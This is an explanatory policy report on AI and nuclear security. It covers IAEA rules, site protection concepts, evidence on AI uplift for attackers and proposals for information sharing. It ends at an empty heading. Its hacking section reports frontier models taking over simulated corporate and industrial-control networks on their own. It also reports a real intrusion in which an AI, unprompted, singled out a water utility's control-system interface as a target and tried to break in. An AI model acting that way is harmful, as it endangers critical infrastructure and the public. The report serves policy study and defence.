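# Artificial intelligence in nuclear security: what policies are proposed and which are under way

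## What is nuclear security, and where does AI come into it?

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" against nuclear or other radioactive material, or the facilities and activities connected with it. The quoted words come from *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013), the top-level security guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that advises governments on the subject. The two main dangers are that somebody steals enough material for a nuclear bomb, and that somebody damages a nuclear facility so badly that it releases radiation. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both because guards, attackers and the engineers who run nuclear sites can all use it.

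Nuclear security is related to nuclear safety and nuclear safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm they do. For example, the designers of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant settled the height of its seawall before construction began, and that decision contributed to the severity of the 2011 accident (Verma and Williams, *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, 2025). Safeguards are the checks by which the IAEA verifies that a state is not misusing its nuclear facilities or diverting material from peaceful use (IAEA, *Safeguards explained*). For example, an inspector may count the fuel in a store and compare the total with the state's declaration. Safeguards address possible wrongdoing by the state itself, whereas security is mainly concerned with criminals and terrorists.

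The IAEA accepts in its 2022 glossary that no exact line divides nuclear safety from nuclear security, since safety covers harm from radiation whatever the cause. A sabotaged reactor is therefore a problem for both. AI developers add to the confusion by using the word "safeguards" for the refusals and filters in their products. In this report, "model protections" means those refusals and filters, and "safeguards" always means the IAEA's checks.

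Groups such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, also use "nuclear security" to mean the prevention of nuclear war. This report uses the IAEA's narrower meaning, which doesn't cover AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

### Who is responsible

Each government is fully responsible for nuclear security in its own country. The IAEA verifies compliance with safeguards agreements, but its role in security is limited to services that states request. Anita Nilsson, who directed the IAEA's Office of Nuclear Security from 2002 to 2011, draws this contrast in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025). One service the IAEA offers is a peer review mission called IPPAS, in which visiting experts compare a state's practice with the treaties and the IAEA's guidance. These missions have covered computer security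 since 2012, according to the IAEA's *Computer Security in the Nuclear World* (2023).

The central treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979. Its physical protection duties originally applied only to material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to protection against sabotage. It also added twelve principles for national systems, which states must apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. Nilsson counted 165 parties to the convention and 137 to the amendment in April 2025. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, separately obliges every UN member to account for nuclear material and protect it from non-state groups. The convention does not list threats, so each government decides what its sites must withstand.

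For methods, states can turn to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series, a set of guidance documents that began in 2006 and had produced 48 titles by Nilsson's count. It has four tiers:

- **Fundamentals**, a single volume, contains the objective of a national security system and its twelve essential elements.
- **Recommendations** cover what states should do. The best known is INFCIRC/225, on physical protection, which had been the IAEA's primary security publication for nearly thirty years before the series existed, according to NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025).
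- **Implementing Guides** explain how a state can carry out the recommendations.
- **Technical Guidance** deals with particular methods, such as computer security techniques for nuclear facilities.

None of it is binding. In IAEA documents, "should" means there is an international consensus that states need to take the measure or an equivalent one. Consensus is slow to build. All member states have 120 days to comment on a draft. Drafting of the revised Fundamentals was to start in January 2025, and they are due in 2029, according to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024).

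Guidance gains legal force when a state writes it into law. A national regulator then licenses sites, inspects them and punishes breaches. The IAEA wants that regulator to be functionally and financially independent of the companies it oversees and of anyone who promotes nuclear power. The operator, the company or institute that holds the licence, has the prime responsibility for protecting its site.

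The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018) compares two ways to regulate nuclear security. Under prescriptive rules, the state lists the security measures and the operator installs them. Compliance is easy to inspect, and the state need not share secret threat assessments, but the rules suit unusual sites poorly and the operator has no duty to ask whether the measures are enough. Under performance-based rules, the state sets a goal and the operator designs a system to meet it. This leaves more room for new technology, including AI, but it works only if both the state and the operator have security expertise and the operator can protect secret information. States can combine the two approaches in many ways.

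### How a site protects itself

A hypothetical site has a power reactor, a pond of used fuel and a research building. A vault in the research building holds three kilograms of plutonium, and a teaching laboratory down the corridor holds 100 grams.

Under the *graded approach*, the operator gives the strictest protection to the material and systems whose loss would do the most harm. The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories according to how hard it would be to make a bomb from it. Two kilograms or more of plutonium that has not been in a reactor is Category I, so the vault gets the heaviest protection. The 100 grams in the laboratory fall into Category III. Used fuel is only about 1% plutonium by weight, but a full pond holds far more than two kilograms of plutonium, which would put it in Category I. The IAEA's table places it one category lower because the fuel is so radioactive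 that a thief would struggle to handle it. For the reactor, where the worry is sabotage, the level of protection depends on how much radiation an attack could release.

Using assessments by intelligence services, police and other agencies, the state draws up a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that the operator must be able to stop. For the imagined site, it might describe six armed people who have power tools, an accomplice on the staff, and the skill to tamper with the alarm computers. Real design basis threats are secret. The IAEA advises states to consider attacks on computer systems when they write the description, including attacks that falsify data without disabling anything. The state must accept any remaining risk.

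Planners can write that risk as a product:

risk = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds × harm if it does

Nobody can estimate the first term with much confidence, so the IAEA's guide allows planners to assume that an attempt is certain. The result, called "conditional risk", is an upper bound on the risk and a fair way to compare two designs for the same site. AI would change this figure mainly through the middle term, which better alarms would lower and better-informed attackers would raise. Because the calculation assumes an attempt, it would not reflect any increase in the number of people who try.

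The timing of *detection, delay and response* determines whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose a sensor raises the alarm as the six attackers cut the outer fence. They need twelve minutes to reach the material: two to cross the yard, four to break into the research building and six to open the vault. Armed guards arrive after eight minutes, with four to spare. If the fence sensor fails and the first alarm comes only when the attackers start on the vault, they need just six more minutes, and the guards arrive two minutes too late. The barriers are as strong as before, but half of the delay they provide now comes before the alarm and no longer helps the guards arrive in time. Under performance-based rules, an operator may accept weaker barriers if its guards are fast enough.

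*Defence in depth* means that the site has several successive layers of protection, so that no single failure, such as that of the sensor, opens the way to the vault. The layers are fence sensors, cameras, a guarded door, an alarm on the vault itself, and control computers with no connection to outside networks. Some layers protect against the *insider*, the IAEA's word for a person with authorised access who could commit a crime or help others to commit one. For example, a technician who steals a few grams of plutonium every month doesn't have to cross a fence, but careful accounting for the material can expose the loss.

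### Three roles for AI

Defenders at the imagined site could use AI to watch the cameras and the computer network day and night and call a human when something departs from the normal pattern. The IAEA's 2023 bulletin gives particular attention to detecting false readings. An intruder who has broken into a plant's computers may send such readings to the control room, so that staff see a normal plant and take the wrong action. Software that compares many signals at once may notice small inconsistencies that people miss. Experts from 13 countries worked on such techniques in an IAEA research project on computer security incidents. Nilsson adds face and image recognition at the gates, and better estimates of where radioactive material would spread after an attack.

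IAEA staff were cautious about going further. Scott Purvis, who then headed information management in the agency's nuclear security division, said in the same bulletin that a model's output is hard to trust because people often cannot tell how the model reached it. Purvis saw the greatest difficulty in using models to replace sensors that measure something directly or staff who know the quirks of their plant. AI models have improved a great deal since 2023, but operators still have to justify their trust in an alarm system to regulators.

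Attackers can use AI too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, held workshops on this in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, and published the results in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*. The experts there worried that AI could piece together scattered public information about a site, help plan an attack, and deceive staff with convincing false messages. They thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones, because the main obstacle for a would-be bomb-maker is getting the nuclear material, which is kept behind physical barriers. That judgement came from preliminary discussions, and the forum calls for more research.

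In its last role, AI is an installed system that attackers can target. An operator that puts face recognition on its gates has one more computer to defend. Nilsson warns that someone who tampers with such software could reverse its conclusions, so that it accepts a stranger as a member of staff. False or badly chosen training data can also cause problems, long before anyone attacks. Beyond security equipment, Verma and Williams list AI in reactor core design, maintenance planning and schemes to run reactors with few or no human operators, as well as a chatbot that Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, developed with Microsoft. They fear new kinds of failure, new openings for attackers, and staff who lose their skills.

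The Frontier Model Forum left this last role out of its study, understandably, since it is concerned with the misuse of its members' models. Its fairly calm conclusions therefore do not extend to AI inside the plant. A single system can also fill more than one role. Software that watches the network for intruders helps defenders, which also makes it among the first things an intruder would want to mislead. A policy that only encourages sites to adopt AI may therefore leave them with more to protect.

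Legal authority over the three roles is uneven. A nuclear regulator can order an operator to test an AI alarm system before relying on it. It has no comparable power over a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public, even if a buyer is planning a theft. This gap causes much of the policy debate.

### Four families of proposals

Some proposals would have AI companies and nuclear specialists share more information. The companies lack the secret knowledge needed to judge whether their models help an attacker, and the specialists often do not know what the models can do. The Frontier Model Forum wants the two groups to agree on the most plausible threats, design unclassified tests of AI models, and exchange warnings more regularly. Governments would have to take part, since they hold most of the secrets.

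Other proposals are for building and testing tools. Government and university laboratories do much of this work, and the IAEA coordinates some of it. Nilsson wants research into how to authenticate information that comes from AI and how to detect any change to the software in nuclear control systems.

Governments and national regulators are responsible for regulation, with outside advice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a strategic plan for AI that distinguishes levels of automation and considers how much oversight each may need. NTI (2026) has published a paper on strengthening the IAEA's recommendations. Nilsson doubts that states need to rewrite the treaties, whose principles seem broad enough to cover AI.

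The proposals for holding governments, operators and AI companies to account come largely from universities and independent institutes. Verma and Williams call for a global observatory that would track AI across the nuclear sector, consider the public's hopes and fears as well as experts' views, and guard against regulators growing too close to the industry they oversee. They also want people in every part of nuclear work to declare when they use AI. They write that its uses are many and growing but poorly recorded.

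## How much does AI add to the threat?

Most of the proposals assume that AI makes it easier to steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site. The evidence for this is mainly expert opinion, along with an experiment with volunteers, tests of AI models on simulated computer networks, and investigations of a few real intrusions.

### The 2025 expert project

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) is the fullest statement of expert opinion. It reports the results of a project run by the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation. AI developers and nuclear security specialists met online in July and October 2025, and the organisers also consulted experts from both fields. Sarah Case Lackner is a former IAEA nuclear security officer, and Zaheed Kara is an AI safety researcher.

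The participants looked only at theft of Category I material and sabotage that releases enough radiation to harm people outside the site, and only at attackers who misuse general-purpose models. They did not consider AI installed at nuclear sites or highly radioactive material that is useless for a bomb but could contaminate a public place.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, paid for the workshops. Lackner and Kara call the research independent and the views their own, but Kara was working for the Forum by the end of the project. The programme of a panel that VCDNP held with the Forum on 2 December 2025 lists Kara as the Forum's AI safety manager. The two authors' conclusion that most of the work of reducing the risk falls to the nuclear sector suits the funder, but they give a reason for it that holds regardless of who paid. Anyone can disable the protections in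 an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, so developers cannot prevent all misuse.

Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases: choosing a target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying out the attack. The participants generally agreed that AI would help most in the first two. The nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its sites, for example in licence applications and environmental assessments, but there is too much of this material, and it is too technical, for most attackers to use. A model that can read and compare all of it could do much of the work for them. The participants also expected models to help with malicious code. They expected less help in the third phase, because attackers probably still have to enter the most dangerous sites in person.

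The Frontier Model Forum calls AI a possible "accelerant" of existing threats. An accelerant can do a lot of harm without creating a new kind of attack. At the hypothetical site with the plutonium vault, a model would not shorten the six minutes that attackers need to open the vault, but it might help them choose another site where the guards take longer to arrive, making success more likely. It might also help a group that could not have planned a raid before, and the conditional risk figure would not count that extra attempt.

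Lackner and Kara explain why the experts see the material as the main obstacle. A modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but such a group might manage a crude device using information that is already public. If so, a chatbot that explains bomb physics adds little, and guarding the material matters far more. The Forum adds that testers can look for knowledge that is dangerous in itself in biology or chemistry, but such knowledge is hard to find in the nuclear field, so it may make more sense to stress-test nuclear sites than AI models.

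Some participants doubted that the newest models add much, because earlier software could already sift large amounts of data quickly. Lackner and Kara leave the question open. The December panel, which included speakers from the IAEA and the international police organisation INTERPOL, leaned towards seeing a larger effect. Its published highlights include the view that AI can give less sophisticated attackers entirely new capabilities, as it has in cybercrime. Both views could be right, since AI may give beginners skills that professional gangs already have, but discussion alone cannot settle how much beginners gain.

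### An experiment with beginners

In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a consultancy that tests AI models for national security risks, published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). To measure *uplift*, the ability an attacker gains from AI beyond what other public tools give, they asked 527 people without expert knowledge to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, using a model that was not yet on the market.

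The nuclear part had 135 participants, none of whom had completed more than two courses in nuclear science. Each played a smuggler with $75,000 trying to acquire enough material for one weapon and move it across a border. On the first day, 46 people planned with the model's help and 89 had only ordinary internet search. Of those 89, 45 returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. The design therefore tests separately how much the model helps people write a new plan and how much it helps them improve an existing one.

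Technical experts scored the plans on accuracy and completeness, and specialists in terrorism, organised crime or security work scored them on whether the plotter would be caught. Neither group knew which plans the model had influenced. Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as "material" only if at least one score improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans.

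| | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Acquire and smuggle bomb material | Expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation |
| Plans written or revised with the model | 91 | 78 |
| Material uplift | No | Yes |
| Share where experts rated the model's instruction expert-level or better | 26% | 68% |
| Experts' estimate that such a plan would deliver the material or weapon | 8% | 23% |
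| Benchmark from past cases | 17% | 7% |

The estimates in the fifth row are averages from whichever group of experts was more pessimistic. The researchers based the nuclear benchmark on 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, which leaves four successes, or 17%. This figure is shaky because a theft that nobody noticed would not be among the 23.

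The radiological result matters because nuclear security covers all radioactive material. The experiment found material uplift in the one part of the field that the Vienna project left out. The experts' reasoning suggests an explanation. If radioactive sources are easier to get than plutonium, knowledge is a bigger part of the obstacle for an attacker. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, but they gave high priority to finding out why the model helped. After Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a repeat test.

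The nuclear result is only partly reassuring. With about 45 people in each group and a demanding definition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers recommend investigating why the model helped users reach expert-level nuclear plans in a calibration test. They also deliberately excluded skilled participants because they were testing whether AI creates new attackers. A design basis threat may well describe a trained team with an accomplice inside, and the experiment did not test how much AI would help such a team. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are still expert judgement, although blind scoring and a comparison group make them better evidence than a workshop.

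Amazon had described a similar result in January in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). A Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants found meaningful uplift in the radiological field and placed the model below the risk threshold in the nuclear field. Gupta and colleagues call their model only a "pre-release frontier model", so the two papers may describe overlapping work and should not count as independent confirmation. In both cases the company was testing its own product.

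Other experiments have hardly covered nuclear threats. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of this kind with human participants, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. The tenth, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts, mixed all four fields and found no significant uplift. No public experiment has measured whether AI helps anyone sabotage a nuclear facility.

### Hacking

Hackers were getting into nuclear organisations before AI could help them much. In 2019 malware entered the administrative network of the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in India. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, the malware was built to collect information, not to cause immediate damage. The intrusion did not affect the systems that run the reactor, which were on an isolated network.

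The Kudankulam attack supports the view that well-designed barriers limit the damage. The attackers also gathered information, which the Vienna participants expected AI to speed up. Isolation is not a complete defence, since Stuxnet, the malware that hit Iran's uranium enrichment programme, got into isolated systems and disrupted physical equipment.

Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's Office of Safety and Security Coordination, told NDTV in June 2026 that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants" and that the agency is helping states to prevent it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said nuclear plants already use a lot of AI in their design, safety and operations. Neither cited a case in which attackers had used AI against a nuclear plant. NDTV added that small modular reactors, which are newer and more automated and which operators may sometimes run remotely, could give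 hackers more ways in.

The Vienna participants expected AI to help more with planning an attack than with carrying it out. For hacking, that expectation looks much weaker than it did in 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two models it tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

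AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an attacker must cross in many steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model took over a corporate network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the same 32 steps. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial controls. By May it had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

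The ranges are much easier to attack than a nuclear plant. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The results do show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, which matters most for sites that rely on barriers and monitor their networks poorly.

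A real intrusion followed a similar pattern in January 2026, when an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into a municipal water utility in Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies. The security firm Gambit found the evidence, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers the part concerning the utility's *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), the AI identified an interface to these systems as a valuable target without being asked to look for them. It then tried to get in and failed. A nuclear plant should be harder to enter than a city waterworks, but an attacker with AI no longer needs to know what a control system looks like to find one.

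Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, considers it "highly likely" that criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure* (Milmo, 2026). Criminals use ransomware for extortion, and the forecast covers hospitals and food supply as well as power stations, so it is weak evidence about nuclear sabotage in particular. The government's National Risk Register for 2026 is more specific. It lists AI-enhanced cyber-attacks and insider threats as risks to civil nuclear plants, according to *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026). The register is the public version of a classified assessment, so outsiders cannot check the evidence behind it.

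How much AI adds to the threat also depends on how quickly defenders adopt it. Participants in a VCDNP workshop in June 2026 were concerned that nuclear security staff were falling behind their adversaries in AI, according to VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI*. If they are right, even a modest gain in attackers' abilities would matter more, since attackers and a site's own staff can use the same tools to find its weaknesses.

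### Wider warnings

Stephen Herzog, Berke and three colleagues argue in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, June 2026) that AI companies may be the first to notice a dangerous capability but need weapons experts to judge how dangerous it is. They want a standing forum where the two groups can do this together. The article appeared two months after more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction.

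Herzog and colleagues take their main examples from outside the nuclear field. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Several developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Herzog and colleagues warn that AI could also expose nuclear staff and facilities to combined cyber, physical and information attacks. They cite NTI's 2026 paper on the IAEA's recommendations, which argues for better guidance but does not measure the threat. They also write that AI may eventually help "potential proliferators" overcome the obstacles to building a bomb.

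That last warning rests on Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, who built a mathematical model of the contest between states that hide weapons programmes and the inspectors and intelligence services that look for them:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The "relative advantage index" (RAI) at time *t* is *P*, the ability to evade detection, minus *D*, the ability to detect. When the index is positive, a secret programme is more likely to succeed. Allison and Herzog start with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, in line with the consensus that detection is ahead today. They assume that *P* grows along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower, because commercial demand drives AI development. Detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to wider inspection powers.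 If *P* doubled twice, to 80, while a single reform raised *D* to 70, the index would reach +10 and the advantage would shift to the state hiding a programme.

The model's units are abstract and its results depend on the growth rates put into it. Allison and Herzog say that it is a way to organise thinking and not a forecast. They also discuss the political scientist Alexander Montgomery's opposing argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is already everywhere, so most states will have people who know how to use it. The model describes governments that build weapons in secret, which is a matter for safeguards, and is not evidence about criminals who want to rob or sabotage a nuclear site.

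## Who should share what with whom?

Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the threat, partly because no single group has all the facts. Several groups therefore want AI developers and nuclear security experts to share more information with each other, and want the same between governments and between the operators of different sites. In each case, the people with the most useful information have reasons not to share it.

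### AI developers and nuclear security experts

Lackner and Kara first recommend a standing channel between experts in AI and experts in nuclear security. It could consist of regular, informal meetings whose participants may not later reveal who said what. Civil society organisations with close links to both fields would convene them. Few people are expert in both fields, and Lackner and Kara think either group would go wrong working alone. They also expect the meetings to cover AI that helps defenders.

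Nuclear experts and AI developers would meet regularly, because models change quickly. The experts would describe the attacks that worry them most, and the developers would explain what the newest models can and cannot do. At the rate of improvement that the UK's AI Security Institute measured in hacking, a yearly briefing would be badly out of date for most of the year.

The Frontier Model Forum's plans overlap with this, since its tests would be based on shared threat models, which describe who might attack, how, and where AI would help them. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is broader than the 2025 workshops because it covers radiological as well as nuclear threats. The Forum will publish material from this work only after experts have reviewed it, because a paper on how AI might help attackers could be useful to them.

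The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information privately with each other. It covers flaws in their models, such as ways around the protections; threats to the models, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and dangerous capabilities, including any that bear on nuclear weapons. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have started sharing. A company may use the information it receives only for listed purposes, such as better tests or stronger filters. The agreement covers nuclear threats, but the practical results described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* concern cyber and biological risks. The Forum wants to bring in other AI companies and is considering how to share with governments. Developers cannot learn much about nuclear sites from the exchange until nuclear specialists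 take part.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to closer contact. Operators and regulators may not disclose a site's weaknesses, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to design tests or decide what level of risk is serious. Liability is another obstacle, because a developer that admits its model found a weak point could face a lawsuit, and an operator that admits the weak point exists could face a penalty from its regulator. Because developers compete with each other, they must also avoid breaking antitrust law when they pool information. The Forum had to set up legal and technical arrangements before its members could share anything.

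Specialists from the two fields have met several times since Lackner and Kara's paper came out in December 2025. On 2 December, VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held a half-day meeting followed by a panel, both under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The panellists asked for a common vocabulary. At an IAEA conference on computer security in Vienna in May 2026, VCDNP organised a panel with specialists from the IAEA, American and Australian laboratories and the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates.

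In a talk at the same conference, Mara Zarka of VCDNP recommended that people from different fields set up informal channels on the use of AI, according to VCDNP (2026). This suggests that the standing channel did not yet exist five months after Lackner and Kara proposed it. In June, VCDNP held a two-day meeting of regulators, operators, vendors and AI professionals. One of their main worries was that regulators were lagging behind AI developers. These were separate events with their own programmes, whereas the proposal depends on the same people meeting often enough to trust one another.

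### An imagined exchange

The Frontier Model Forum maintains that nuclear experts can tell developers about credible threats "without revealing sensitive details". At the hypothetical site with the plutonium vault, guards take eight minutes to arrive, and the operator worries that a model could work out this figure by combining public documents, none of which contains it. In telling a developer about this threat, the operator cannot show the documents and ask whether the model's answer is right, because confirming the answer would reveal the response time.

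A nuclear expert who knows several such sites could tell the developer in general terms that a model may be able to infer guards' response time from papers that each look harmless. The expert could then write a set of papers for a fictional site. Together, the papers would imply that its guards need fifteen minutes to respond.

The developer gives the papers to two models and asks each about the site twenty times. The older model finds the fifteen minutes in two attempts and the newer one in fourteen. The developer reports both scores at the next meeting.

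The developer has learned that the danger lies in combining documents about a site, and can train the newer model to refuse that kind of request. The operator has learned that deleting the figure from published papers no longer hides it. Its staff can then run the same test on its real documents, using a computer inside the site, so that nobody outside learns the eight-minute figure.

The operator's half of the lesson will last longer than the developer's, because an attacker can remove an open-weight model's training to refuse. However, the scores from the exchange do not show whether any real site has published enough to reveal a weakness. The participants would also have to restrict who sees the invented papers, because readers could learn from them what sort of weakness the experts worry about. And the developer has to be willing to report a bad score in front of possible competitors.

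### Governments

A government cannot safely share its design basis threat with another government, since this would show what its sites can and cannot withstand. It can more easily share information about past incidents. The IAEA has collected and shared some of this information since 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling, through its Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB). IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023) explains how the database works. Any state may join, and each participating state appoints an official to send and receive reports, but none is obliged to report anything.

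Reports cover theft, loss, smuggling and other cases in which nuclear or radioactive material escapes a regulator's control, including failed attempts. Each report has two parts, which go to different readers:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Date, place, type of incident, material involved, whether the authorities recovered it | A summary of what happened |
| Participating states | Always receive it | Receive it unless the reporting state restricts it |
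| Participating international organisations | Always receive it | Never receive it |
| The public | Sees only general statistics | Sees only general statistics |

The form's two parts let a state warn others quickly while withholding sensitive details, for example until a trial is over. But Part 1 does not cover the thieves' methods, so if a gang used a chatbot to plan a theft, that detail would belong in Part 2, where a state can withhold it. The official responsible for the database might also never learn of it if the police report only to a court. Adding a question about AI to Part 1 would be a small change, but states would have to agree to it.

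The database also covers only material, so it would leave out a case in which someone used AI to break into a reactor's control system but stole nothing. The IAEA has a separate, round-the-clock website where governments exchange urgent information in a nuclear or radiological emergency, whether an accident or an attack caused it. Neither system is an obvious place to report a failed intrusion that moved no material and released no radiation, though other governments might learn the most from such a case about how attackers are starting to use AI.

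Governments can also share information directly. The IAEA gives officials in its network one another's contact details and encourages them to cooperate, for instance when material seized in one country came from another. Two governments could use the same contacts to pass on a warning about AI without putting it in a database that 145 states can read.

### The United States and China

Experts from the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have made a tentative start. They met at VCDNP's offices on 5 December 2025, a day after the IAEA's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains officials and hosts unofficial talks, organised the meeting and published the chair's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy*, on 12 January 2026. It was a "track 2" meeting, meaning that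 the participants came from outside government and could not commit their countries to anything.

The experts thought AI would probably make nuclear facilities more vulnerable to hacking and could make them easier for criminals or terrorists to attack. They recommended that the two countries share good security practices, perhaps through a code of conduct, and write guidelines for using AI in designing and running nuclear facilities. They also wanted the governments to set up a working group on civil nuclear cooperation and to explore working together to prevent non-state groups from misusing sensitive nuclear technology. Several other recommendations concerned safeguards.

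The experts said that mutual suspicion and economic competition limit what China and the United States will do together, and they expected cooperation mainly on technical matters and on preventing incidents. Both governments would benefit from stopping a terrorist attack on a reactor, whichever country is ahead in AI. But a detailed account of how an AI system protects a Chinese plant would also interest an American military planner, and vice versa. General guidelines are therefore easier to share than descriptions of real installations.

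Such talks could also include staff of AI companies. Jones (2025) proposed inviting them to nuclear policy workshops and unofficial diplomatic meetings in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network. The commentary is mainly about nuclear weapons, but its argument that AI companies need help to understand nuclear risks also applies to theft and sabotage.

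The experts in Vienna had hoped that meetings between the two presidents in 2026 would lead to official talks on civil nuclear matters, including AI. The presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May, and the Chinese foreign ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said one purpose was to keep AI models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which the White House calls "super intelligence" incidents, and to hold the next round of the dialogue by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

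The White House did not mention nuclear facilities when it described the US-China channel for AI incidents. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date, and the governments have not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. It is therefore unclear whether an AI-assisted attack on a nuclear plant would count. President Trump did not want to open up American AI to China because the United States was "leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

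### Operators

In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) collected the views of specialists at US national laboratories and found that nuclear security organisations often learn little about one another's experience with new technology. They recommend that the US Office of International Nuclear Security, which helps other countries protect nuclear material, publish case studies of successful AI projects and lessons from the first operators to try them. Most of the specialists also wanted the office to act as a "translator" between AI developers, security staff and regulators.

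A useful case study would describe what the system does, what it cost, how many hours of work it saved and how the number of false alarms changed. It could not safely include camera positions or the conditions in which the system misses an intruder. For example, the operator of the plutonium vault could report that new software had halved its false alarms, which would be useful to other operators but tell a thief very little. It could not safely report that the software often missed people in fog, because a thief could use that to choose when to break in.

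Other buyers of the same software need to hear about its failures, such as problems in fog. Case studies that contain only successes would make AI look more reliable than it is, and each operator would have to discover the same faults alone. Publishing failures is useful even when it embarrasses someone. For example, the specialists whom Baweja and colleagues consulted still cite the 2014 sabotage of Doel-4, a Belgian reactor, as evidence that badge records and camera footage are not enough to detect an insider.

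Operators could solve part of the problem by publishing successes and general lessons, and confidentially telling one another about specific faults. A regulator or an office like the American one could pass on the warning without naming the site. The operator would still need some assurance that it would not be punished for an honest report, and the software vendor would probably object if its customers were warned before it had a chance to respond.

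Another way to avoid the secrecy is to study an invented case. The International Regulatory Laboratory, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, did this for AI that monitors a nuclear power plant in real time. Specialists from across the nuclear field started with a problem, worked out how AI might solve it, and used a mock exercise to consider the implications for safety, security, safeguards and the environment. The project published the results of this first round in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Regulators in any country can read them because they contain no real plant's secrets. However, an invented plant can only have the faults its creators thought of, so it can't replace a report on software that has run for a year at a real one.

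### Is informal exchange enough?

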